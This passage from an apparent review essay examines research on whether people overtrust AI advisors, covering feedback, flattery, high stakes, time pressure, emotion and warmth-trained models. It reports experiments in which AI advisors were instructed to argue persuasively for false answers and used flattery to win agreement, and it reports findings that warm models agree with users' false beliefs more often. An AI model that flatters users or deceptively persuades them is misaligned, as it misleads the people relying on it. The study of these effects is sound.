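| 3 (participants sure and right) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (participants sure and right) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 (participants sure, half of them right) | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

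When people got feedback, they relied much more on an advisor that had been right, but without feedback the advisor's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisors. The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback caused the difference, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. They ran the first two experiments at different times, so the participants might have differed in other ways.

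But feedback also made people more likely to accept a good advisor's first mistake. In the third experiment, the advisor's last answer was always wrong. People who knew that all four of its earlier answers had been right accepted the last one 67% of the time, compared with 38% for people who had the same advisor but no feedback.

Their reaction was reasonable. They had just learned that they had been confidently wrong about two of the first four questions and that the advisor had been right about both. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People with well-calibrated trust in a good advisor will accept its rare errors unless something about the particular answer shows that it is wrong.

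It is harder to say whether people relied too much on the advisor that was always wrong. In the first experiment, 61% followed it after watching it fail four times. But by the Bayesian benchmark described earlier, someone who starts out expecting 90% accuracy, as firmly as if they had seen ten answers, should still expect 64% accuracy (9 out of 14) after four straight errors. If they have almost no idea of the answer, following the advisor is defensible. The mistake would then be the high starting expectation, which four errors are too few to undo.

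### Noticing errors without blaming the advisor

In the first four conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback could partly tell good advice from bad. When the advisor disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They were sure of their own answers to these questions, and those who were right often kept them. But in the fifth conversation, people whose advisor had been wrong every time relied on it as much as others relied on the one that had been right.

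Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable. If so, a doubt that nobody confirms may have little effect on their trust. This would be a serious problem for the track-record view, which holds that each error a person notices should lower their trust.

Participants' ratings of the advisors were somewhat more accurate than their decisions about whether to follow them. Without feedback, participants in the second experiment rated the always-right advisor as making fewer errors than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), although they followed all three equally. With feedback, participants in the first experiment rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability at only 2.5 out of seven, but most still took its advice on the last question, an overreliance that a study measuring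 only trust would have missed.

### Does trust start high and only fall?

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisors and lose more of it after errors than they gain after successes. In the first experiment, when an always-wrong advisor disagreed with participants, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In the second experiment, without feedback, persuasion did not change systematically in any group.

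The evidence that trust falls is stronger than the evidence that it cannot rise. In the first experiment, the always-right advisor's success rate rose from 80% to 95% over four conversations. In the fourth experiment, the planned comparison found a rise from 83% to 90%, which could have been due to chance. But that comparison was biased against finding a rise, because the advisor had mostly argued for the truth in the opening conversations and did so only half the time in the last one. When the researchers compared conversations in which it argued for the truth equally often, the rate rose from 74% to 90% (p = .041). A good record probably increases reliance, but reliance that starts near 80% has little room to rise.

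Reliance stayed flat without feedback, which doesn't fit easily with two simple accounts of how trust becomes inflated. Reliance should have grown if conversation itself built trust, or if people counted every error they missed as a success, as in the learning rule described earlier. But conversations in the first experiment averaged only 1.2 minutes and about six messages, so people had little chance to form a bond. These experiments vary the length of experience only slightly and barely test the effect of closeness.

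The third experiment tested whether conversation adds anything. Half the participants saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" naming the answer, with no argument. They accepted the wrong answer on the last question 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation. On the main measure, however, a good record helped hints about as much as it helped conversations. People may have learned how far to believe a source without developing any personal trust in it.

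### Human advisors and flattery

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 American adults online and gave some an AI advisor and others another participant as their advisor. Across all the conversations, people ended up with the AI advisor's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. Nobody told them which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly, perhaps because its messages were about four times as long.

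A good record also helped the AI more. On the last question, people followed the AI's advice 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%. The AI may have earned this extra trust, rather than benefiting from favouritism towards machines. The human advisors had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned, often about subjects they didn't understand. Even when that answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A comparison with human experts might have given a different result.

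Flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with success. The odds that the AI persuaded someone were about 1.5 times as high when it flattered them, and about 2.5 times as high when it did so in its opening message. This fits the closeness view, but flattery wasn't assigned at random, and the AI used it more often with people who already agreed with it. Looking only at opening messages reduces this confounding but doesn't remove it. Flattery also can't be essential, because GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, persuaded most people while using flattery in only 8% of conversations. GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, used it in 40% of conversations about the same questions.

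Participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university. None of the four experiments paid people for correct answers, and participants might have been more careful with something at stake. Whenever the advisor was wrong, it was lying on instruction and arguing for the false answer as persuasively as it could. An AI system that made an honest mistake might hedge or contradict itself, giving people more signs that it was wrong.

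### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind followed people for longer, on a subject where feedback is scarce. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about the user.

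Ratings of closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness by 0.14 points each, and people's willingness to follow its advice by 0.08 points. Their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change. This pattern held whether or not the chatbot knew anything about them.

The flat ratings of appropriateness may mean that people came to think more highly of the chatbot without its replies getting better. The closeness view predicts this, and is also consistent with closeness and perceived competence rising together. But nobody scored the advice, so this isn't evidence of overtrust. People may have started out too sceptical. They may also have learned to ask better questions, which would have made the chatbot more useful to them. About 10% of those who had the first conversation dropped out before the last, possibly including some who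 had come to like the chatbot less.

Akbulut and colleagues included one test with known wrong answers. After the last conversation, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ones. People with a personalised chatbot accepted impossible suggestions no more often than people whose chatbot was not personalised.

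This result provides very little evidence about experience, because everyone took the test after five days of use. Without an earlier test, or a comparison group new to the chatbot, nobody can tell whether the five days made people more gullible. It also provides little evidence about closeness, because personalisation hadn't made people feel closer to the chatbot. The groups would be expected to do equally well even if the closeness view were right. In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted, on average, about half a plausible suggestion more than those with no personalisation. If that difference is real, it isn't overreliance, because people were supposed to accept the plausible suggestions.

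Another change could matter more in the long run. By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Those whose chatbot either had a memory or had no personal information about them had also become less comfortable asking people. Friends are among the few who can correct bad relationship advice, so someone who consults them less will discover fewer of the chatbot's mistakes.

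Five days may also cover only the start of the process. In the month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, people felt less understood as the weeks went on.

### Trust during joint writing

Trust can also rise within a single task. In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 people wrote a short argumentative essay with help from GPT-4.1. Before each request to the model, they rated how much they trusted it to support them and how confident they were that they could write the essay alone. Trust rose by 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, or about half a point over a typical session of four or five turns. Confidence in their own ability fell by about the same amount.

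Most participants' trust changed little, which the average does not show. Park and colleagues counted trust as changed only if it ended at least two points above or below where it started. By that standard, trust rose for 15.6% of participants, fell for 1%, and stayed stable throughout for 76.5%. Those whose trust rose had started at 4.0 on average, compared with 6.0 for the stable group.

Park and colleagues infer that trust rises mainly among people who begin with little of it. This is partly because of the scale, since someone who starts at six out of seven cannot go up by two points. There may also be a harmless explanation, that sceptics tried the model, found it better than they had expected and corrected their undertrust. The study can't distinguish this from inflated trust, because an essay has no answer key and the researchers did not measure the model's accuracy.

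The fall in self-confidence may affect reliance more than the rise in trust does. Experiments on algorithm aversion showed that people decide whether to use advice by comparing its source with themselves. Someone who loses faith in their own writing may therefore hand over more of it without thinking any better of the AI. Confidence fell by two points or more for 27.5% of participants. These participants asked the model for direct edits to their text more often than those whose confidence was stable. However, people who trusted the model more tended to lose less confidence in themselves, so trust in the AI did not simply replace self-confidence.

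### When the work goes visibly wrong

Programming gives people more chances to catch an AI system's mistakes. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71 computer science students before and after a class on GitHub Copilot, and again after a ten-day project. In the project, each student used Copilot to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines.

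| Students who said their trust had | After the class | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Risen | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| Not changed | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Fallen | 16.9% | 36.6% |

Students' trust in GitHub Copilot did not fall on average with extended use, although falls in trust became more common. Average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose slightly, from 2.96 out of five before the class to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project. Longer experience seems to have divided the students. Of those whose trust had risen in class, about half said it rose again during the project and 40% said it fell.

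The students' reasons suggest they were responding to Copilot's work. Among students whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, and among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. Many students, whether their trust rose or fell, said Copilot needs a competent programmer to do the parts it can't. One described repeatedly asking it which file to change and finally having to "go and find it myself."

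Copilot may have given some students better code than others, in which case both the rises and the falls in trust could have made it more accurate. Shah and colleagues can't confirm this because they did not score the code each student received. The early rise is also weak evidence about how experience affects trust, because the class included a lecture on how language models work and demonstrations of Copilot's features, which students often gave as reasons for trusting it more.

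Trust changes even faster when people see each result immediately. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026), 132 students in Shanghai decided how many of 100 virtual coins to invest in each of seven rounds, with advice from a chatbot that was secretly a human operator. The researchers had fixed the outcomes in advance, with losses in the fourth and sixth rounds. Trust ratings rose from 7.4 to 8.2 out of ten over three gains, fell to 6.2 after the first loss, rose to 7.3 after another gain and fell to 5.5 after the second loss.

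The students' ratings followed the chatbot's record closely, but their reliance on it, as shown by their investments, changed much less. They invested an average of 76 coins in the round that produced the first loss and 71 in the next. In the final round, straight after the second loss, they invested 79, more than in any earlier round, perhaps because they had nothing left to save for.

The experiment also gives some support to the idea that people forgive a friendly system. Half the students had a chatbot that spoke to them as a friend, and half had one that called them "master." After the first loss, ratings of the friendly chatbot fell by 1.5 points and ratings of the servile one by 2.6. The study describes friendship as a buffer against lost trust, but the buffer appeared only in the ratings, since investments fell by similar amounts in both groups.

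### Experienced developers who misjudged their own speed

Even with experience, experts who often see their AI tools fail can badly misjudge how much the tools help. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. It randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed AI had saved them time, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

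The developers misjudged how much AI helped them, which is a different question from how often its code was right. They could see when the code failed, but not how long a task would have taken without AI, because they did each task only once. Years of programming experience could not correct their belief about AI's help because their daily work never tested it.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. Even at the time, one participant warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that citing the result three months later would be a mistake. The same developer had kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them without AI.

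METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks appeared to take 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, although both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others from joining.

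More recent evidence points to larger gains. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent up to eight hours using one of two AI models from Anthropic to make a program run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

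These improvements may have made the developers' old belief accurate without their learning anything. In early 2025 they wrongly thought AI saved them about a fifth of their time. If it really saved the returning developers 18% a year later, the same belief would have been about right. The reverse happened in the earlier worked example, where the user's calibrated trust became overtrust when the AI got worse.

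METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains in the value of their work. They may have become more skilled with AI or more inclined to overrate their gains, and a survey cannot distinguish the two. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

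METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and lowered their estimates accordingly. If so, learning about one trial corrected their beliefs more than daily use of the tools corrected other people's.

### Whether the work exposes errors

Trust rose where people had little chance of discovering the AI's mistakes, as with relationship advice and essays. It fell, at least for some people, when code failed, they lost money or an experimenter revealed the right answer. Whether the work exposed errors explains this difference better than how long people spent with the AI. People relied less on a bad advisor after five short conversations with feedback. After five days without feedback, people's opinion of a chatbot rose even though they thought its replies were no more appropriate than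 before.

Only Jones and colleagues varied feedback and held everything else constant, so the comparison between the other studies is suggestive at best. Discussing a strained friendship differs from fixing a program in many ways besides feedback, including how personal the conversation is. Exposure to feedback also explains the falls in trust better than the rises. When Jones and colleagues withheld feedback, reliance stayed high but did not rise. Something else must have raised opinions of the chatbot in the longer study, possibly growing closeness, growing skill or the correction of early doubts.

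How much a person learns also depends on the kind of error, even within one collaboration. After six months with a coding agent, an engineer may know exactly which bugs to expect from it and still have no idea how much time it saves. The track-record view is probably right about errors that people discover. When errors stay hidden, more experience may make people more confident, but it doesn't give them more evidence.

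None of these studies followed anyone for six months, and those that lasted more than one session did not score the system's answers throughout. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who doubted the advisor kept relying on it until someone told them the right answer. This suggests that when the work itself provides no feedback, a long-term user who suspects a mistake may learn almost nothing about the system from it unless they look up the answer.

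## Do high stakes, time pressure and strong emotion increase reliance?

A person who asks an AI system for help in a crisis may have a lot to lose, little time and strong feelings about the outcome. These pressures may affect reliance differently. High stakes are a good reason to check an answer more carefully, but someone with ten seconds to decide can check very little. Fear or anger might make a person suspicious of advice or grateful for it. Most experiments vary only one of these three pressures.

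### Paying people to be right

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports three experiments, with about 2,500 people in total, that raised the stakes for some participants by charging them for mistakes. Participants could answer or decline to answer six obscure questions about films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and an AI model that got almost all of them wrong. Participants in the higher-stakes groups earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing.

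In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people with no money at stake and the second for people with money at stake.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available | Answered correctly, AI available | Requests for AI advice, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants heard about the payments once | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% | 5.4 → 4.9 |
| Participants saw a reminder before every question | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% | 5.3 → 4.5 |
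| Reminders, and AI advice appeared automatically | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% | Not applicable |

Having money at stake made people with AI more careful. They asked for less advice when they had the choice, and they got more answers right. But they still did much worse than people without AI, who were right about 28% of the time even with nothing at stake. In the second experiment, people who had both AI and money at stake got about three-quarters of the questions wrong and lost an average of 6 cents per question, so they would have done better to decline every question.

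Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change how much people think they need to know before they answer. Their confidence data allow a simpler explanation, which is that people mistakenly believed the AI and so felt sure enough to answer. In the first of the three experiments, people with money at stake gave an average confidence rating of 38 without AI and 74 with it. The payments made answering worthwhile for anyone more than 50% sure. If we read the ratings as percentages, people with AI were sensible to answer, given what they believed.

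This overtrust appeared within six questions, before anyone could have grown close to the system. The mistake was understandable, because more capable models, including GPT-5.5, failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. People who expected useful advice were wrong mainly about this model and these questions.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about 28 of the 40 images. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus, while the other read that it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50. With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate overall, and it made more mistakes on the images that the AI got wrong. Although their reliance differed, the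 groups showed no detectable difference in trust (both had a median score of 3.38).

In Johnson's low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer to decide was associated with roughly triple the odds of keeping a correct answer when the AI disagreed (an odds ratio of 3.09). In the high-stakes group, extra time made almost no difference (an odds ratio of 3.09 × 0.32 = 0.99). Johnson concludes that people with more at stake deferred increasingly to wrong advice as they took longer, which is a stronger claim than these estimates support.

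It is also unclear how much the stakes differed. Both groups gave the task the highest possible median rating for importance, so the story about a deadly disease may have added little. The larger bonus also had a stricter target, with 90% accuracy required for the full amount. Someone who always followed the AI would be right 70% of the time, enough to keep two-thirds of the small bonus but none of the large one. The high-stakes group had more reason to overrule the AI, so its greater overreliance is surprising. Perhaps the target looked so hard that people doubted their own judgment.

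*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* reports a similar pattern among 302 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right half the time. They earned 50 cents for each correct answer and, in one condition, also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. The threat of a loss made people spend 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer on their final one, but overall accuracy barely changed. Relative self-reliance, the share of correct first answers that people kept when the AI wrongly disagreed, fell by 6% among those who saw no explanation of the advice and by 8% among those who saw explanations written by ChatGPT. It did not fall among those who saw the AI's most influential words highlighted.

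In both experiments, people worked harder without getting better at spotting bad advice. They may not have known what to look for, since people who judge such reviews without help are right only about 55% of the time. But some of those who answered the film questions would have seen the film and could try to remember it. Higher stakes may reduce overreliance only when people have their own knowledge to use. The experiments also differed in other ways, though, including whether people could decline to answer.

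Experiments without AI have also found that extra effort is not enough to prevent errors. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered some of their 1,236 student participants in Nairobi very large payments for solving problems that tend to produce biased answers. Response times rose by 40%, but performance improved only very slightly or not at all.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether an AI gave right or wrong answers to reasoning problems. Across three experiments with more than 1,300 participants (Wharton Executive Education, 2026), wrong answers consistently made people less accurate. In one experiment, they paid people for each correct answer and gave them feedback, but the faulty AI still reduced accuracy. This is compatible with Jones and colleagues' finding that feedback reduces reliance on a bad advisor, since the reduction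 can be partial.

### Simulated life-and-death decisions

The payments in the AI experiments were small, and people may behave differently when lives, rather than 10 cents, depend on the answer. Researchers cannot put lives at risk, so they have to simulate the danger.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to imagine directing drone strikes. They showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a strike, and told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

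In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Each photograph was marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard or read a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random. Participants never found out whether they or the robot had been right.

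| | First experiment (135 students in a laboratory) | Second experiment (423 Americans online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

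The reversal rates include cases where the robot happened to be right. Together with the fall in accuracy, they imply that when the robot disagreed, people gave up roughly half of their correct answers in the first experiment and about 70% in the second.

Participants were selective about following the robot. Those who reversed their answers had been about 50% confident in them, compared with about 66% for those who held firm. In the second experiment they also rated the robot's ability at the task above their own (3.8 against 2.9 out of five). Given that belief, it was reasonable to defer when unsure, but nothing in the robot's performance justified the belief.

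A humanlike manner had little effect. In the first experiment, people were no more likely to follow a life-sized robot in the room than the same robot projected on a screen. In the second, they reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that did not look human, and 65.1% with a machine that gave its opinion in a text box. The difference gives the closeness view some support, but conversation added only three or four percentage points to a rate that was already very high.

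The experiments by Holbrook and colleagues provide less evidence about the effect of high stakes than their setting suggests, because they had no low-stakes version for comparison. People might have deferred just as often about which buildings had blue doors. Imagining deaths may even have made participants defer less, since those who had first seen civilians were less willing to change their answer than those who had first seen enemies. The researchers also acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful, and they recruited students and members of the public rather than soldiers.

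One experiment came closer to real danger by staging a fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, deliberately guiding half of them badly. They then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, pointed towards an exit at the back of the building rather than the doorway participants had come in by, which had exit signs. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those it had guided badly earlier.

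This result is hard to explain on the track-record view, because half of these people had watched the robot fail minutes earlier. But that was only 13 of the 26 people, so up to a fifth of the wider population might refuse to follow such a robot. The robot also pointed to a real exit, so following it was not clearly a mistake. Smaller follow-up studies are better evidence of overreliance. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

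The researchers suspect that participants saw the robot as an authority figure because the situation was urgent. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that people in earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. This suggests that the emergency made a difference, although a simulation differs from a smoky corridor in many other ways. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers also suggest that participants may have wanted to be polite, thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment, or realised they were safe. Participants who knew the smoke was fake would have risked nothing by following an unreliable robot.

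Researchers can stage an emergency to show that people will follow a machine that has just failed, but to show that danger is the cause, they would need to run the test with and without the emergency, keeping the building, robot and errors the same. Such experiments are rare because they are expensive and hard to run. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a virtual version that would let researchers test more of these factors, though participants wearing a headset also know that they are safe.

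Overreliance is even harder to establish after a real accident or military strike. Holbrook and colleagues knew what each participant had decided before the robot gave its opinion, and whether that decision was correct. Investigators of a real strike may have no record of what the operator thought before seeing the AI's recommendation. Without that record, they cannot easily tell whether the operator gave up a correct judgment to follow the AI, would have made the same mistake alone, or had false information from another source.

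### Ten seconds to decide

Time pressure is easier to create in a laboratory. In the hotel review experiment, one condition paid the 50-cent bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. People took about 30 seconds per review without the limit and about 20 with it, so they rushed more than they needed to.

Their judgment got worse, most clearly among people who read ChatGPT's explanations. They accepted less of the AI's good advice and more of its bad advice, so they had become worse at telling the two apart. The paper attributes this to heavier reliance on the AI, and one participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But a general increase in reliance doesn't explain the result, because people would then have accepted more of the good advice too.

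Experts moved closer to the AI's estimates under time pressure. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology professionals, most of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. For half of the images, a ten-second countdown ran on the screen.

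The researchers measured how far each person had moved from their first estimate towards the AI's:

reliance score = distance from first to final estimate / (distance from first to final estimate + distance from final estimate to the AI's)

A score of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. The average score rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant but small difference. If a pathologist first says 20% and the AI says 40%, a score of 0.49 would give a final estimate of 29.8%, and a score of 0.55 would give 31%.

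It is also not obviously a mistake. In a later analysis of the same 28 people, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report how far the estimates were from the true values:

| | Average error alone | Average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 points | 11.7 points |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 points | 12.2 points |

The countdown made people less accurate when they worked alone, so they had good reason to rely more on the AI. The AI reduced their average error both with and without the countdown. It seemed to help more under time pressure, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

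The AI also made some assessments worse. Pathologists need to know whether a sample has enough tumour cells for a genetic test, and the researchers used 25% as the cut-off. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, a person moved from the correct side of the cut-off to the wrong side, in line with the AI's estimate. The AI moved people from the wrong side to the correct one in only 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, with 19 in each condition, but it seemed to make them more serious. The final estimates in these cases were wrong by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it, though that difference is uncertain with so few cases.

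Some of this apparent reliance may be ordinary inconsistency. An expert who looks at the same image two weeks later may give a different answer even without the AI, and the reliance score counts that change as movement towards or away from the AI. Nobody in the experiment made a second set of estimates without the AI, so we cannot tell how much of the change the AI caused. The countdown could also have made people's answers more erratic.

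Agreement with the AI may be as risky as disagreement. In the 2024 analysis, when the AI's estimate was wrong but close to their own, pathologists gave it more weight than when it was far from their own (0.60 against 0.43) and were more confident in their answers. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance do not capture this false reassurance because they cover only disagreements. Time pressure slightly weakened the effect, perhaps because it left pathologists less time to compare the two estimates.

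Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. When Shaw and Nave put people under time pressure, an accurate AI made up for some of the accuracy they lost, while a faulty one still made them less accurate. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency clinicians, cites earlier research in which people were more likely to switch to an AI's recommendation when they had more time. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which it had the opposite effect.

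Some of the disagreement might come from whether people see the AI's answer before or after making their own decision. If they see it first, accepting it is the quickest option, so a deadline should increase reliance. If they have already decided, they need time to reconsider, so a deadline may make them stick to their own answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when the advice came before their own decision. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the hotel reviewers saw the advice second and still accepted more of it when it was wrong.

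### Angry and happy drivers

Emotion is the least studied of the three. In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023) tried to influence the moods of 48 students before they used a simulated self-driving car. The students wrote for 12 minutes about something that had made them happy or angry, or about what they had done the day before. Each then drove with two robot assistants that announced hazards and sometimes asked them to take the wheel. One assistant was always right, and the other got one in three pieces of information wrong.

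Mood had no significant effect on general trust in the car's automation or on how often drivers did what the assistant asked. Angry drivers had the highest average trust score (4.97, compared with 4.75 for neutral drivers), although earlier research on people had found that anger lowers trust. Mood affected answers to only two questions about emotional attachment. Angry drivers were less likely to say they would feel a loss without the assistant (1.3, compared with 2.4 for neutral drivers and 2.5 for happy ones). Happy drivers with the reliable assistant were more likely than neutral drivers to say that they and the assistant had invested emotionally in working together (2.9, compared with 1.7).

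If anything, this suggests that feelings can change how attached people are to a system without changing how reliable they think it is. But the trust scale may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect of mood. General trust was only slightly higher for the assistant that was always right than for the one that was often wrong (4.89 against 4.66), which could have been due to chance. With 16 people in each mood group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

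The moods were not very strong either. Writing raised average anger from 1.1 to 3.1 out of seven, and the rise in happiness, from 3.9 to 4.4, was not statistically significant. The two differences in attachment may also be due to chance, since the researchers tested many questions.

Mood may have affected attention more than trust. When the researchers paused the simulation and asked what was happening on the road, drivers in the happy group scored 52%, compared with 72% in the angry group and 71% in the neutral group. As on the routine view, a happy driver could miss an assistant's mistakes without trusting it more. But the writing task barely made people happier, so the happy group may have happened to include less attentive drivers.

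The drivers' anger or happiness was also unrelated to the car. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump or a failing marriage is upset about the subject of the question, and may want reassurance as much as accuracy. That could make them more likely to accept a comforting wrong answer, or it could lead them to seek a second opinion from a doctor or a friend. We can't determine which is more likely from an experiment on mood and driving.

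## Do AI systems become less accurate when users are emotional or invested?

As in the worked example, a user can come to overtrust an AI system simply because the system becomes less accurate. This could happen in emotional or long conversations if systems are less accurate in them than in ordinary ones. Someone who has learned how reliable a chatbot is by asking about recipes and taxes would then expect too much of it when asking about a divorce.

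Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers send scripted messages to a model and score its replies. These tests measure how often the model is wrong or agrees when it shouldn't, but not how much people trust it.

### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmer models are less accurate. The Oxford researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. They then compared each warm model with its original on questions with known answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

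*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) compared models trained to be warm with the original models. The warm models made more errors on all four kinds of question, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine and averaging 6.8. The difference was 11 points when the user's message also stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 12.1 points when the user expressed both a false belief and an emotion. The 6.8, 11 and 12.1 point figures are the same in the July 2025 preprint and the version that *Nature* published in April 2026.

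These figures compare two models that received the same message, so they don't directly show how much worse one model gets when its user becomes emotional. But the original models also made more errors when users stated false beliefs, so a warm model's error rate probably rose by more than 5.3 points (12.1 − 6.8) between a plain question and an emotional one that stated a false belief. A user who judged the warm model by its answers to plain questions would overestimate its accuracy by at least that much when upset and mistaken.

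Sadness widened the accuracy gap between warm models and the originals the most. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between models and tasks, warm models' error rates were 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals' when users said they were sad, compared with 7.4 points higher when users only asked the question. The gap was also 7.4 points when users mentioned the stakes, and anger, happiness and expressions of closeness to the model did not change it significantly. The closeness result is weak evidence about real relationships, because one sentence about feeling close to a model is very different from months of talking to it.

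Any further training can damage a model, so the extra errors might not have come from warmth. To check this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Something about the warm replies therefore caused the damage. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in general knowledge for the smallest one, so they had mostly kept the ability to answer correctly.

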